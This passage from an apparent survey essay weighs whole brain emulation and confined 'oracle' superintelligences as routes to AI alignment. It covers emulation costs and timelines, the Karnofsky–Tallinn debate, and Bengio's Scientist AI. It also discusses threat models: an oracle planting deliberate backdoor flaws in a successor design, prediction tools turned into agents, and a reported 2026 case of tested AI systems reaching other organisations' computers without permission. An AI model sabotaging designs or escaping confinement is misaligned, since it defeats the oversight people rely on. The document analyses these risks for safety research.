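*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) illustrates the moral objection that Salamon mentioned. It describes an emulated person called Emma, whom a company creates after AI catastrophes have led to a ban on larger AI models. The company expects to adjust her connections by trial and error and test her for safety in a high-security laboratory. If Emma can suffer as the original person could, the company would be experimenting on a prisoner. The original might have consented before the scan, but Emma could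 change her mind, and the company would then have to release someone it hadn't finished testing or keep her there against her will. We have more reason to trust an emulation the more human it is, but the tests also become harder to justify.

### Three proposed uses

The 2026 memo also considers how emulations could improve safety if they arrived. Its author expects AGI to exist by then and to be cheaper and more capable, so emulations would be worth having only if they offered something AI systems couldn't. The most promising candidates are that an emulation is a particular person, with that person's expertise, and that it has human values. The author gives little weight to two other possible advantages, which are that emulations would have predictable limits and that they could meet a public demand for human involvement in oversight. Engineers could more easily design an AI system with predictable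 limits, and biological people with AI tools could do the oversight.

The most common proposal is to copy a few trusted people and run them at high speed while others are building superintelligence. The memo argues that the copies would arrive too late, and that an hour of their work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a skilled professional's. The people chosen would also have to accept at least temporary death, and everyone else would need confidence that the copies were accurate enough to do months or years of useful work. Developers might cut the cost by training a smaller neural network to imitate an emulation. The network might reproduce the next few seconds of someone's behaviour, but nobody knows whether its beliefs would develop over years as the person's would, which is what we would need to trust.

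A more ambitious proposal is to start with an emulated person and gradually raise their intelligence until they become a superintelligence with human values. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* grants that a true emulation might become such a superintelligence and then somehow stop AGI from killing everyone, but considers research towards emulation dangerous. The memo's author replies that if a small chemical change can alter someone's personality, a change large enough to make them superintelligent would be much riskier. Its effects might also be harder to understand than those of a change to an AI system whose design people control. Several participants in the 2010 discussion also doubted that a greatly enhanced emulation would keep its original values, and one thought that preserving them would require much the same theory as building a Friendly AI. If so, this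 proposal postpones the alignment problem without making it easier.

Other developers would also have to stop improving ordinary AI, which would start out better than emulations and be easier to improve. Tallinn similarly compared helping emulated people keep up with AI to helping horses keep up with cars.

The third proposal is to study an emulation as an example of human values and use the results to align other systems. This would take only a few emulations, but a single one might not be representative because people's values differ. The memo's author thinks it would add little, because language models have already learned a great deal about human values from human writing, and researchers can interview living people, which doesn't require a fatal brain scan. Neuroscience would probably produce any useful discoveries about how the brain forms values long before anyone finished an emulation.

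This last objection seems right about most of what researchers would want to know. But an emulation would allow one kind of study that is impossible with living people. Researchers could present the same person with the same moral arguments in a hundred different orders, each time from the same starting point, and see which conclusions depended on the order. That would help anyone who wanted to align an AI with what people would value after careful thought. According to the memo, however, long reflection is the hardest behaviour both to emulate accurately and to check.

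### Twenty years instead of four thousand

Salamon's 4,000 years depend on running emulations a thousand times faster than real time. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that they could run at up to about five times real time. A detailed simulation must update its neurons every tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and all its processors must finish one step before starting the next. At a thousand times real time, each step would have to take a ten-millionth of a second, less time than a message takes to travel between processors and back. The author made these estimates with a lot of help from Claude and calls them rough, but even ten times real time looks unlikely on the hardware the memo assumes.

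At five times real time, a four-year lead gives 20 subjective years. We can see what that is worth by returning to the example in which alignment takes 50 years on average. The table gives the chance that emulated researchers finish within a four-year lead, assuming that they do as much in a subjective year as today's field does in an ordinary one and that all of the work speeds up:

| Speed | Subjective years | One stage of 50 years | Two stages of 25 years |
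|---|---|---|---|
| Real time | 4 | 8% | 1% |
| 5 times | 20 | 33% | 19% |
| 100 times | 400 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 times | 4,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In this model, the lead almost guarantees success if the emulations run at a hundred times real time. At five times, it improves the odds considerably, but failure is still more likely than success. With a single stage, the project would need a lead of about seven years for an even chance of success.

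Slow, expensive emulations would also be less dangerous. If each one needs about 20,000 high-end AI chips, by the memo's estimate, a hostile emulation would struggle to steal enough to run a second copy unnoticed. The fiercely competitive market that Shulman described could not develop until costs had fallen enormously. We are therefore unlikely to get both the gradual arrival that Eckersley and Sandberg hoped for and the sudden gain of 4,000 years.

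Defenders of emulation can reply that the memo's comparison with AI depends on the AI systems being trustworthy. If people could already trust AI researchers with alignment, they wouldn't need emulated ones, and if they can't, it doesn't matter that AI is cheaper. Biological researchers are also cheaper than emulations, but hiring more of them would not get 20 years of consecutive thought done in four. If alignment requires long stretches of serial work, working five times as fast may be worth a very high price, at least for a small team. The team also wouldn't have to compete with AI in the marketplace if governments had stopped everyone from building more powerful systems.

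Defenders can also question the figure of five, because it assumes a detailed simulation on present kinds of hardware. By one estimate cited in the memo, the brain's useful work may require about a thousandth of the simulation's computing power, so simpler models or specialised chips might run much faster. But nobody has shown that such a model would still behave like a particular person. Small errors in simulating how synapses change could also accumulate over twenty subjective years, and the team would have to rely on its members' judgement as much at the end of those years as at the beginning.

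## When brain emulation could arrive, and whether the work speeds up AI

Nobody has yet emulated the brain of any animal, even a worm with 300 neurons. Emulating a person takes both a scan of that person's brain, to show how their neurons connect, and the general rules by which neurons respond and change. Even a perfect scan would be useless without the rules. The 2026 memo expressing doubt that emulations would matter for AI treats getting the scan and finding the rules as largely separate problems.

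A program can also look like an emulation without being one. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a program a simulation if it only gives the right outputs, and an emulation if it produces them by the same internal causes as the brain. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if a friend asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make up an answer.

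### Scanning one brain

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and, by the memo's count, 170 trillion synapses. At roughly 100 bits per synapse, the wiring diagram would fit into about two petabytes (two million gigabytes), which is easy to store but much harder to extract from the brain. Images have to show details about 15 nanometres across, and no known method can do that throughout a living brain, so the scan would destroy the brain.

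One method is to cut the brain into very thin slices and image them with electron microscopes. The memo's author puts a mouse brain at 80 microscope-years (20 microscopes running for four years). A human brain is about 2,400 times as large, so it would take 190,000 microscope-years and cost around $100 billion. The memo describes the mouse scan as if somebody had already done it, but the largest piece of mouse brain densely mapped so far is a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole. The 80 microscope-year figure resembles a Wellcome Trust projection, cited in *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026), of 20 microscopes running for about five years. Zanichelli and colleagues think a five-year scan of a mouse brain would need 40 to 50 microscopes, which scales up to between 480,000 and 600,000 microscope-years for a human brain.

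Expansion microscopy may be cheaper. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells it to about 16 times its original width, which lets an ordinary light microscope pick out synapses. They can also stain particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly can't distinguish. The best demonstration so far took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, and at that speed a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. Another light microscope works 56 times as fast, but its images are far too coarse for tracing every neuron. No existing instrument combines that speed with the finer resolution. If engineers could build one, imaging a human brain would take 16,000 microscope-years. Enough of these microscopes to finish in a year would cost about $4 billion at today's prices, or $1–2 billion in parts if built in bulk.

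Software then has to follow each neuron through the images, and people have to correct its mistakes. In a sample of about one cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected. At that rate, correcting the tracing of a whole brain would take 300 billion hours. Schons reports that PATHFINDER, a tracing program from Google, reduces the human work about eightyfold. That would still leave nearly 4 billion hours, a year of full-time work for almost two million people.

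E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. It gives each one a different combination of proteins, which works as a barcode that software can use to match separated pieces of the same cell. In a small volume of mouse brain, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate. Barcoding may be hard to extend to a whole human brain. *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of Dalrymple's plan for a crash programme to emulate people, treats this as a possible obstacle.

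Schons expects software to take over nearly all the proofreading within a few years. But proofreading one rodent neuron costs about $1,000, and the cost of the whole process would have to fall to one cent per neuron to bring a human wiring diagram down to a billion dollars.

### Learning how neurons change

Models that leave out the slow changes in synapses can't form new memories, because a brain keeps a lasting memory by changing its connections. In these models, signals pass between the neurons and die away without changing the connections.

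To let an emulation's synapses change as they do in a living brain, researchers need to know the rules that govern those changes. The methods that can show every synapse kill the tissue, so they can't track the same synapses over several days in a living brain, which would be the obvious way to learn the rules.

The memo's author suggests growing neurons in dishes instead. Technicians would stimulate each neuron in a known way, wait for a set time, then kill it and examine its molecules. Each measurement might cost $30 to $100. A million would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, more than the cheapest version of the scan. Nobody knows how many measurements would be enough, because nobody has tried to learn the complete rules for even one type of neuron, and the human brain may have several hundred types. Neurons in a dish may also behave differently from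 neurons in a brain.

Zanichelli and colleagues hope that researchers can learn to predict what a neuron does from what it looks like. Researchers would record the brain activity of a small animal, map the wiring and molecules of the same brain, and train a model to predict the activity from the wiring and molecules. They could then apply the model to larger brains, which can't be recorded completely. The best recordings in mice cover about a million of some 70 million neurons, and a single probe in a human brain picks up around a hundred.

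There is some evidence that this could work, since the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength. But knowing a synapse's strength at one moment isn't enough to predict how it would respond to a week of new experience, which we would need to do to emulate a researcher.

### What it would take to run one

Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements for brain emulation "radically uncertain". A 2008 study estimated them at between 10^15 and 10^30 operations a second. The range was so wide because nobody knew how much biological detail an emulation needs, which is still unknown.

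The memo assumes a moderately detailed model in which each neuron has five compartments. A simple program that updated every synapse 10,000 times a second would need 400,000 to a million H100s, an Nvidia AI chip. Most neurons fire only a few times a second, so more than 99.9% of those updates would change nothing. The memo therefore assumes a program that updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it, which would need 10,000–40,000 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, one emulation would cost $20,000–80,000 an hour.

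That range looks low by the memo's own figures. The state of the synapses takes up three to five petabytes, and each chip has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding it all in fast memory would take 37,500 to 62,500 chips. The lower numbers seem to require compressing the synapse data.

| Quantity | 2026 memo | Alternative | Basis of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion | 86 billion | Zanichelli and colleagues |
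| Synapses | 170 trillion | 100 to 1,000 trillion | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Electron microscope scan | 190,000 microscope-years | 480,000 to 600,000 | Their mouse estimate, scaled up |
| Chips per emulation | 10,000 to 40,000 | 37,500 to 62,500 | The memo's figure for memory |
| Cost per hour | $20,000 to $80,000 | $75,000 to $125,000 | The same chips at $2 an hour |

The number of synapses is the most important uncertainty in the table. The memo's 170 trillion is close to the 164 trillion that Zanichelli and colleagues give for the neocortex alone. If the whole brain has 1,000 trillion, emulation would require about six times as much memory. The memo is based mainly on their report, so where the two agree, they are not independent evidence.

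Even so, a lack of chips is unlikely to hold emulation back. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, such as the one xAI has assembled, could run one emulated person on the higher estimate of the computing needed and perhaps ten on the lowest, but researchers are much further from having an emulation to run.

### Worms, flies, fish and mice

Scientists published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986 and have since mapped about ten individual worms. The best current model, BAAIWorm, has a simulated body and reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl. Its synapses don't change, so it can't learn as a real worm does, and it doesn't represent any particular worm. One practical difficulty is that a crawling worm bends and swings its head so much that researchers have never recorded more than about half its neurons at once.

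The wiring diagram also leaves out some of what the neurons do. In one experiment, scientists used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals travelled between more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often took different routes than the wiring suggested, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they don't touch. A human scan that recorded only connections could miss these chemical signals, and it couldn't be repeated because the scanning would have destroyed the brain.

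The fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, and scientists have complete wiring diagrams for a female brain and for a male's entire central nervous system. In 2024, a group at Berkeley built a model from the female brain. When they simulated sugar on its taste neurons, activity spread to the feeding neurons, roughly as in real flies. But most of the model's neurons stayed inactive, and it could not fly, court or learn.

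Work on larval zebrafish has come closest to producing the data that an emulation needs. Researchers from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded about 70,000 neurons in one fish while it responded to its surroundings, then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and the team expected to finish the wiring diagram in 2026. The team has already published a test in which models predict thirty seconds of the fish's brain activity from the previous ten.

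The densely mapped cubic millimetre of mouse brain contains about 120,000 neurons. By January 2025, people had fully checked about 1,700 of their axons (long output fibres). The most detailed models of the mouse brain cover regions such as a column of visual cortex with about 50,000 neurons.

A group at Fudan University in China has simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. The simulation ran on 14,000 chips and took about ten hours to cover five minutes of brain activity. The group estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers, but MRI cannot show individual cells. They also gave each neuron only 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The work shows that computers can handle this many neurons, but the wiring is too inaccurate to expect the model to think like the researcher who was scanned.

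### Before AGI or after it

In 2014, Anders Sandberg published a simulation of possible arrival dates for whole brain emulation. According to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, his median date is 2064, and researchers tend to believe that the first AGI will not be an emulation.

Schons is more hopeful. He thinks researchers could accurately emulate a fly or a larval fish in three to eight years, given about $100 million. If that works, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these dates optimistic and says the human one could be 20 to 50 years too early. His range therefore extends to the late 2090s and easily includes Sandberg's 2064.

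The two men may also have different achievements in mind. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would behave like a generic human rather than a particular person. Salamon's case for emulation depended on choosing a trustworthy person and copying that person's knowledge and character. Schons treats this as a further step and gives no date for it.

If AGI has a constant 5% chance of arriving each year, the chance that nobody will have built it is 32% by 2048 and 14% by 2064. If the yearly chance is 10%, those figures fall to 10% and 2%. Emulation could therefore come first, but only if AGI arrives late and researchers get lucky in the laboratory.

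More funding could make brain emulation arrive sooner. Fewer than 500 people work directly on it, and the memo's author guesses that it receives tens of millions of dollars a year. But a field this small can't spend a billion dollars well at short notice, because it would first have to train people and build laboratories. The author expects almost no benefit from such an investment if AGI is less than five years away.

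AGI might then finish the remaining work quickly. The memo's author estimates that after AGI it would take 3 to 12 months to learn the rules by which neurons change, 2 to 4 months to emulate and test a mouse, and another 2 to 4 months to scan a person. These steps mostly have to happen in order. With about $10 billion of equipment and hardly any mistakes, they might take six months in total, but over a year is more realistic. AI can't remove some of the delays, because neurons in a dish need one to three months to mature and gels need time to set.

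This forecast is little help to anyone who wants emulated people to solve alignment. It assumes that superintelligent AI designs the experiments, traces the neurons and works out the rules. People would have little reason to trust a copy of a human mind made by an AI they didn't trust, and if they could trust the AI to make a faithful copy, they would already have solved much of the problem they wanted the copy to work on. A weaker AI that people could supervise might do some of the same work, but it would probably take longer.

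### Whether partial emulations come first

Bostrom worried that work on emulation would produce brain-like AI before it produced an emulated person. tsvibt builds on this worry in an essay to argue that emulation research is net harmful.

An emulation has to reproduce many kinds of cell, several kinds of signal, and processes that take anything from a millisecond to weeks. Researchers will master the easier parts first, so they will have partial emulations before a full one. These might be as limited as a very accurate model of how one neuron behaves over a long time. A partial emulation that captures nothing of what makes brains powerful leaves the project far from its goal, but if it does capture something powerful, AI developers can copy that part, enlarge it and train it, without caring whether the result resembles a person. So tsvibt thinks solving the whole problem would be great, but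 solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of it would be quite bad and is much more likely.

The essay considers several ways around this. A single project could keep its results secret until it finished, but tsvibt doubts that anyone could keep such a large and long project from leaking. Researchers could also try to copy a brain without understanding it, by recording every atom if necessary. But every practical proposal saves effort by working out which details don't matter, and that is a way of understanding the brain.

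They could also leave out the slow changes in synapses, on the theory that those contain the brain's method of learning, which is the dangerous part. That would be safer, but it would produce a frozen emulation. In tsvibt's view, a person who lasts for one minute would be about as useful as a modern language model, which we already have. This seems to me the strongest part of the essay, because it connects the danger to the usefulness. An emulated scientist has to be able to learn, and AI developers are looking for a program that learns as well as a scientist.

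Finally, researchers could use machine learning to fill the gaps in their knowledge. A 2025 neural network, trained on recordings of mice watching films, predicted how tens of thousands of neurons in visual cortex would respond to new films, even without a wiring diagram. By the definition of Zanichelli and colleagues, this is a simulation. tsvibt fears that an emulation completed by such methods might behave like a person for 30 seconds, then gradually drift away from human behavior as learning rules that no human has took over. It would become more capable but less human, which would undermine the reason for thinking it safe.

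Past experience gives some reason to think that brain emulation work won't speed up AI much. The memo's author looked through the main inventions in deep learning and judged that neuroscience had contributed perhaps 5% of progress over the past 15 years and almost nothing over the past five. tsvibt doesn't dispute that the contribution has been small, but he thinks this is because brain emulation hasn't got far enough to offer much. He also points to Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where one neuroscientist describes the aim as finding the brain's "core algorithm". If that is right, there is already demand for what an emulation project discovers.

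Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, agrees that a project aimed at true human emulation would produce dangerous capabilities first. But he defended mapping neural wiring in 2023 and again in reply to tsvibt. He thinks the cortex runs much the same learning algorithm throughout, so anyone who wants to discover that algorithm can study a small piece, as thousands of studies already do. A map of the entire brain would add little to what they can learn.

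Byrnes argues that a complete wiring diagram of the brain would add knowledge of the older regions that produce innate drives, including whatever makes people care about one another. He describes these regions as a few thousand small, tangled groups of neurons, each with its own job. Scientists characterise about ten of the groups a year, so at this rate the work would take centuries. The diagram would show them which groups to study first. The results might help people design an AGI with something like compassion, but they would be little use for making one more intelligent.

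tsvibt does not aim the argument at mapping on its own, thinks that mapping might even do more good than harm, and doesn't know whether it would speed up AI. The two disagree more about how much risk to accept. Many people have claimed that their work would speed up AI a little and alignment a lot, and tsvibt thinks the record is so poor that funders should distrust the next person who says it, however good the argument sounds. Byrnes replies that they still have to examine the argument. He would put a high price on bringing AGI closer, but not an infinite one, because he doesn't believe that anyone can delay AGI forever and so expects that somebody will have to solve alignment. People who share that expectation have a good reason to support wiring maps, and rather less reason to support a full attempt at emulation.

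### A day, or five years

The memo's author estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would bring AGI forward by about a day. He or she assumes that neuroscience as a whole accounts for 3% of progress in AI. The relevant kinds of neuroscience receive $1–2 billion a year, so $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending. Multiplying 3% by 7% gives about 0.2% of a year, or a little under a day, with a range from a few hours to four days.

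The memo's figure is compatible with tsvibt's view. It is an average over everything that neuroscientists do, most of which has no effect on AI, whereas tsvibt is asking what happens if an emulation project gets a long way towards its goal. Such a project could have a large effect on AI even if the average is small.

The memo also considers a sudden breakthrough. It supposes a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience supplies an idea AI developers need, which would bring AGI forward by five years. The expected speedup is therefore one year per decade. If we divide that year evenly among the $10–20 billion that the field spends in a decade, each $100 million brings AGI forward by two to four days.

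tsvibt would object to dividing it evenly. Most neuroscientists aren't trying to reproduce the brain's learning rules in a computer, whereas an emulation project has to. If one well-aimed programme carried a tenth of the chance of a breakthrough, the expected acceleration would be about five weeks. And if that programme did make the discovery, AGI would come five years sooner, while an emulated person might still be decades away.

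The average also misleads when applied to too small a sum, since nobody expects $100 million to produce an emulated human. If Schons's figure of tens of billions means $30 billion, the memo's method implies that the full programme would bring AGI forward by about seven months, even without a breakthrough. The estimate is crude at that scale, but the effect is no longer negligible. A small grant is probably too small to do either harm or good. By the memo's estimate, $100 million spent now would shorten the wait for emulations after AGI by only about nine days, since an AGI would redo most of the work.

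If companies reach AGI within a few years by their present methods, partial emulations will come too late to help or harm. They would matter more if AI progress stalled or governments stopped it, which would also give emulation time to succeed. A ban on large training runs that didn't restrict neuroscience would make the brain's algorithms more valuable to anyone who still wanted to build AGI. Byrnes already sees researchers presenting their alternatives to language models as the safer choice, and he expects that campaigns against today's AI could end up helping those researchers.

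## Confining a superintelligence and asking it questions

Enhanced researchers and emulated brains may be decades away, but people could confine a superintelligence as soon as anyone can build one. They could then question it and decide for themselves what to do with its answers.

### The case for an oracle

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that to do harm, an AI agent needs goals and some means of affecting the world as well as intelligence. Someone with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but can't move, may be very intelligent but unable to act. An agent with internet access can send messages, spend money and break into computers before anybody notices. An oracle, which only answers questions, can affect the world mainly through the people who read its answers, and they can think before they act.

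This route also doesn't depend on another technology, and the owners could ask the oracle about alignment. Bengio's group would start by asking it whether anyone can design a superintelligent agent that is sure to be safe, and if so, how.

The survey *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) concludes that oracles, systems that only answer questions, could be a useful stepping stone to safe systems that act freely. Researchers at Oxford judged oracles safer than unrestricted systems but still dangerous.

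### Whether answering questions requires goals

People who propose an oracle often say that it wouldn't need goals, so it wouldn't have to be Friendly. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky replied that a system needs goals to decide how to think. A hard question has vastly more possible responses than good ones. To find a good one, the system has to choose what information to gather, which methods to try and perhaps how to improve its own program. He thought people overlook this because they don't notice their own goals when answering a question. Somebody who glances at a watch and says "7:30" isn't aware of wanting to answer, or of all the learning that made it possible to answer.

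In his view, the alignment problem comes back as soon as people try to specify the oracle's goal. An oracle whose goal was to answer as many questions as possible might fill the universe with tiny users asking easy questions. Its programmers could forbid it to affect the world except through its answers, but every computer has some other physical effect. A spinning disk, for example, exerts a tiny gravitational pull on objects outside the room, and small disturbances can grow into large ones. No system could obey a rule against all such effects. If the rule covered only the effects that matter, the oracle would have to know what matters to people.

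Yudkowsky accepted that somebody could build an oracle. He wrote in the comments that he reconsidered every year or so how much safety it would add, because Bostrom thought the idea might be important. But he thought its builders would need all the same theory as the builders of any other Friendly AI.

His argument is convincing about search but less so about the kind of goal that makes AI dangerous. A chess program searches through millions of positions for a good move, and its search can leave out the room where the computer stands because the room has no bearing on chess. But a superintelligence that answers questions about politics or AI research has to understand the people who will read its answers, so it would probably know how to influence them. The dispute is about whether it would have any tendency to use that knowledge.

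### A map that doesn't drive the car

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought it would not. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) argued about this by email for six weeks. Karnofsky compared the AGI he had in mind to Google Maps, which plans a route but leaves the driving to the user. It would work in four steps:

1. Turn the user's request into a way of scoring outcomes.
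2. Use a fixed body of data to predict what would follow from each possible action.
3. Score each predicted outcome.
4. Report the best action, and let the user examine the predictions or change the request.

Only the prediction step would have to go beyond what people and computers could already do. Karnofsky saw prediction as a calculation like any other. People can predict the consequences of an action without performing it, and he saw no reason why a computer couldn't do the same.

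Tallinn worried about that step in particular, complaining that all the potential problems had been hidden in the prediction function. He asked what the tool would do with a really hard question, such as P versus NP, if it understood physics better than its makers did. He said they would need some guarantee that it wouldn't take over more hardware to work out the answer.

He also pointed out that someone could easily turn the tool into an agent. A short program could repeatedly ask it what data to send over the internet to achieve some goal, such as removing the oxygen from the atmosphere, and then send the data. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably work. He was more worried that a greedy or malicious owner would use the tool to take over the world, and he didn't think research on Friendly AI would prevent that.

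Tallinn summed up Karnofsky's position as three claims: the first AGI would be a tool of this kind, it would have no harmful side effects, and nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. He gave the combination less than a 10% chance because so many things had to be true at once, and probably less than 1% after considering other evidence. Karnofsky replied that this wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough.

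As with other lists of conditions, we can't infer much from the number of claims alone. A total of 10% requires the claims to average about 46% each, and that average needs its own argument. Tallinn agreed that such a tool is possible, so his figure is not an estimate of whether it is.

The claim that has held up worst since 2011 is that people would leave the tool as it was. Karnofsky expected that developers wouldn't connect it to anything that could act until they were very confident that this was safe. Instead, AI companies started with language models that could only produce text and within a few years had them running experiments and writing code, long before anyone could show that the models were aligned.

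### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has since tried to design a system that could satisfy Tallinn on side effects. His proposal, Scientist AI, would only estimate how likely a statement is to be true. A program that estimates the chance of rain doesn't need a goal of bringing about rain or dry weather, unlike a chess program, which is designed to win. Scientist AI would be trained to explain a fixed body of data, without being rewarded for what happened after people read its predictions. It would also keep no memory between questions, which would make it hard for the system to carry out a plan.

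Scientist AI would also have to distinguish what is true from what people say. Language models learn to continue a text as its author might, and some authors lie or want power. Scientist AI would instead treat it as a fact that an author wrote a sentence, and estimate how likely the sentence is to be true.

Training a system to be accurate could still make it dangerous. As Bengio and colleagues point out, a system that maximised its accuracy over many years might do so by making the world more predictable. An honest forecast can also bring about the event it predicts. If people believe a forecast that their bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails, but if they believe it will survive, it may well survive. Either forecast would be correct, so accuracy can't determine which one to give. The 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen if the forecast had no influence on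 the world. This removes the ambiguity, but the answer may be less useful to someone who intends to act on it.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to limit the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident. In their design, the predictor also estimates whether releasing an answer would cause harm, and other software withholds the answer if the risk is too high. They call a predictor dangerous if it would still cause too much harm with this safeguard in place. Their main theorem is

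probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

We group the possible predictions by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictions in any group, before training has favoured any of them. C is the most that training could multiply that share. With invented numbers, if R is one in a billion, the probability is at most one in a million when C is a thousand, and at most 10% when C is a hundred million.

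The paper argues that R should be tiny because a great disaster would require many wrong answers that fit together. Suppose a harmful plan could succeed only if the predictor overlooked twenty separate dangers, and it had a one-in-ten chance of overlooking each. If the mistakes were independent, it would overlook all twenty once in 10^20 times. But a single false belief might hide all twenty at once, which would make dangerous predictors much more common. The paper also argues that C should be small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. This argument is reasonable, but nobody has measured either R or C.

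The theorem also leaves out much of what worried Karnofsky and Tallinn. It doesn't cover malicious users, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or agents that people build around the predictor. Bengio and colleagues specify what preparing the training data must achieve but don't give a complete procedure for doing it.

Neither critics nor supporters of the proposal have proved their case yet. Critics have to show that training a system for accuracy tends to make it try to influence the world, even if training never rewarded influence. Supporters have to show that they can build a predictor that has no goals but is still capable enough to be worth using, and that its owners would not give it goals later.

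Older proposals for oracles would confine a superintelligence that had already been built, whereas Bengio wants to train a system that never develops the goal of escaping. This seems much safer, but it would be slower, and speed was part of the appeal of confinement. Researchers would have to perfect a new way of training AI before somebody built a superintelligence by the usual methods. The 2025 plan therefore begins more modestly, by adapting existing language models to check what other AI systems propose to do.

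### Answers that people act on

Even a perfectly confined oracle affects the world through the people who act on its answers. Its owners can make it safer by ignoring more of its advice, but this also makes it less useful.

The human reader is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because someone who approves every answer delays the oracle without making it safer. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite a warning that as doctors came to trust APACHE, a program that advised them, they might start following its recommendations automatically and find them increasingly hard to challenge. Officials often follow a procedure exactly so that nobody can blame them for the result, and a superintelligence's advice would give them an even better excuse.

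Owners could act only on answers they can check. This works well when an answer is hard to find but easy to verify, such as the factors of a large number. Trials can test a new drug, though they take years. But nobody can test a plan for governing the world after AGI before using it, and people would most want a superintelligence's help with questions like that.

Suppose the owners of a boxed superintelligence ask it how to build an aligned successor that can act freely, and it replies with a design several thousand pages long that nobody can fully follow. The design may be sound, or it may contain a mistake. If the superintelligence has its own goals, it may also have added a flaw deliberately so that the successor would serve them. Bengio's group warns against asking an untrusted agent for such help because it could propose code with back doors that people can't detect.

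Suppose, using invented numbers, that the owners initially give the design a 60% chance of being sound, a 30% chance of containing an honest mistake and a 10% chance of containing a deliberate flaw. They build small versions and test them. The tests catch two-thirds of honest mistakes but no deliberate flaws, because the oracle knew what people would look for. If the design passes, the chance that it is sound rises to 60/80, or 75%, but the chance of a deliberate flaw also rises, from 10% to 12.5%. Even if the tests caught every honest mistake, the chance that the design is sound would be only 60/70, or 86%. The owners must then either accept a serious risk of catastrophe or not build it.

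They could ask for a mathematical proof, which a simple program can check no matter how hard it was to find. But a proof would only show that the design meets some formal definition of alignment, and people would still have to judge whether the definition captures what they want. Yudkowsky similarly argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* that building an oracle able to answer "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" would be as hard as building a Friendly AI.

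A predictor that really had no goals would help, because the owners could rule out sabotage and look only for unintentional mistakes. But nobody has any data on how superintelligent agents behave, so the predictor's best estimate might be that the design has a 60% chance of being safe. The owners would be better informed, but they still wouldn't have a design they could responsibly use.

### How much time confinement buys

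Sotala and Yampolskiy report a rough consensus that outside constraints might gain time with less advanced AGIs but would be useless against a true superintelligence. In 2026, AI systems that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing reached other organisations' computers without permission. Those systems were agents with tools, so the incidents are weak evidence about a system that can only write answers. They are better evidence about the developers, who failed to confine systems far less capable than a superintelligence. Relying on this route means expecting developers to do much better at a much harder task.

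Even successfully confining one AI would not restrain anybody else's. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay predicted that, because people take time to read and approve advice, the owner of an oracle would soon be overrun by an army of robots built by somebody less patient. Another replied that if researchers can cooperate on Friendly AI, they can also agree to build only oracles. That is a fair answer, but safety would then depend on the agreement as much as on the boxes.

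The owner would also have reasons to loosen the limits. Trading programs decide in fractions of a second, so a firm that waited for a person to approve each trade would lose money to its rivals. The American military has planned to move from having operators approve each attack by a robot to having them supervise and step in when something goes wrong. A dying billionaire might release an oracle for a small chance of a cure, and other people might think it wrong to keep a mind locked up.

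Karnofsky and Tallinn also discussed whether one owner could end the race. Karnofsky thought whoever first switched on such a tool could use it to develop superweapons and stop everyone else, so a one-day lead might be decisive. The world would then be safe from rival AI systems only if the tool's advice was sound, and everyone would be at the mercy of its owner.

Without such a takeover, confinement gives the owner at most as much time as their lead over the next developer. Suppose the lead is two years, and that finding an alignment method and then checking it would each take people 25 years on average. Without an oracle, the chance of finishing both within the lead is about 0.3%. If the oracle makes both stages ten times as fast, the chance rises to 19%. But if it speeds up only the search for a method, and people check the result at their old pace, the chance is about 2%. Even if the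 oracle found a method instantly, the chance would be only 8%, because checking would still take 25 years on average.

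## The routes compared, with and without a delay to AGI

The routes differ in when they could be ready, what could go wrong on the way and how much work would remain. Alignment research by AI systems has its own row in this table because its timing and dangers differ from those of human alignment research.

| Route | Earliest plausible date | Its own dangers | Does the work hasten unsafe AI? | What people must still do | Need for a delay |
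|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct work by people | 2032 to 2039 on one researcher's guess, 2063 or later on Muehlhauser's | Building an unsafe AI by mistake | Often, since much of the research is dual use | Get every builder to use the method | High, especially if the work is serial |
| Direct work by AI systems | Partly under way; OpenAI aims for an automated researcher by March 2028 | A convincing but wrong safety assessment | Yes, the same systems do capability research | Check research that no experiment can settle | Moderate, to allow time for checking |
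| Intelligence amplification | 2053 for small gains, 2057 to 2062 for large ones | Harm to the children; great ability without judgement | Perhaps, once enhanced people join AI companies | Align a superintelligence | Almost total |
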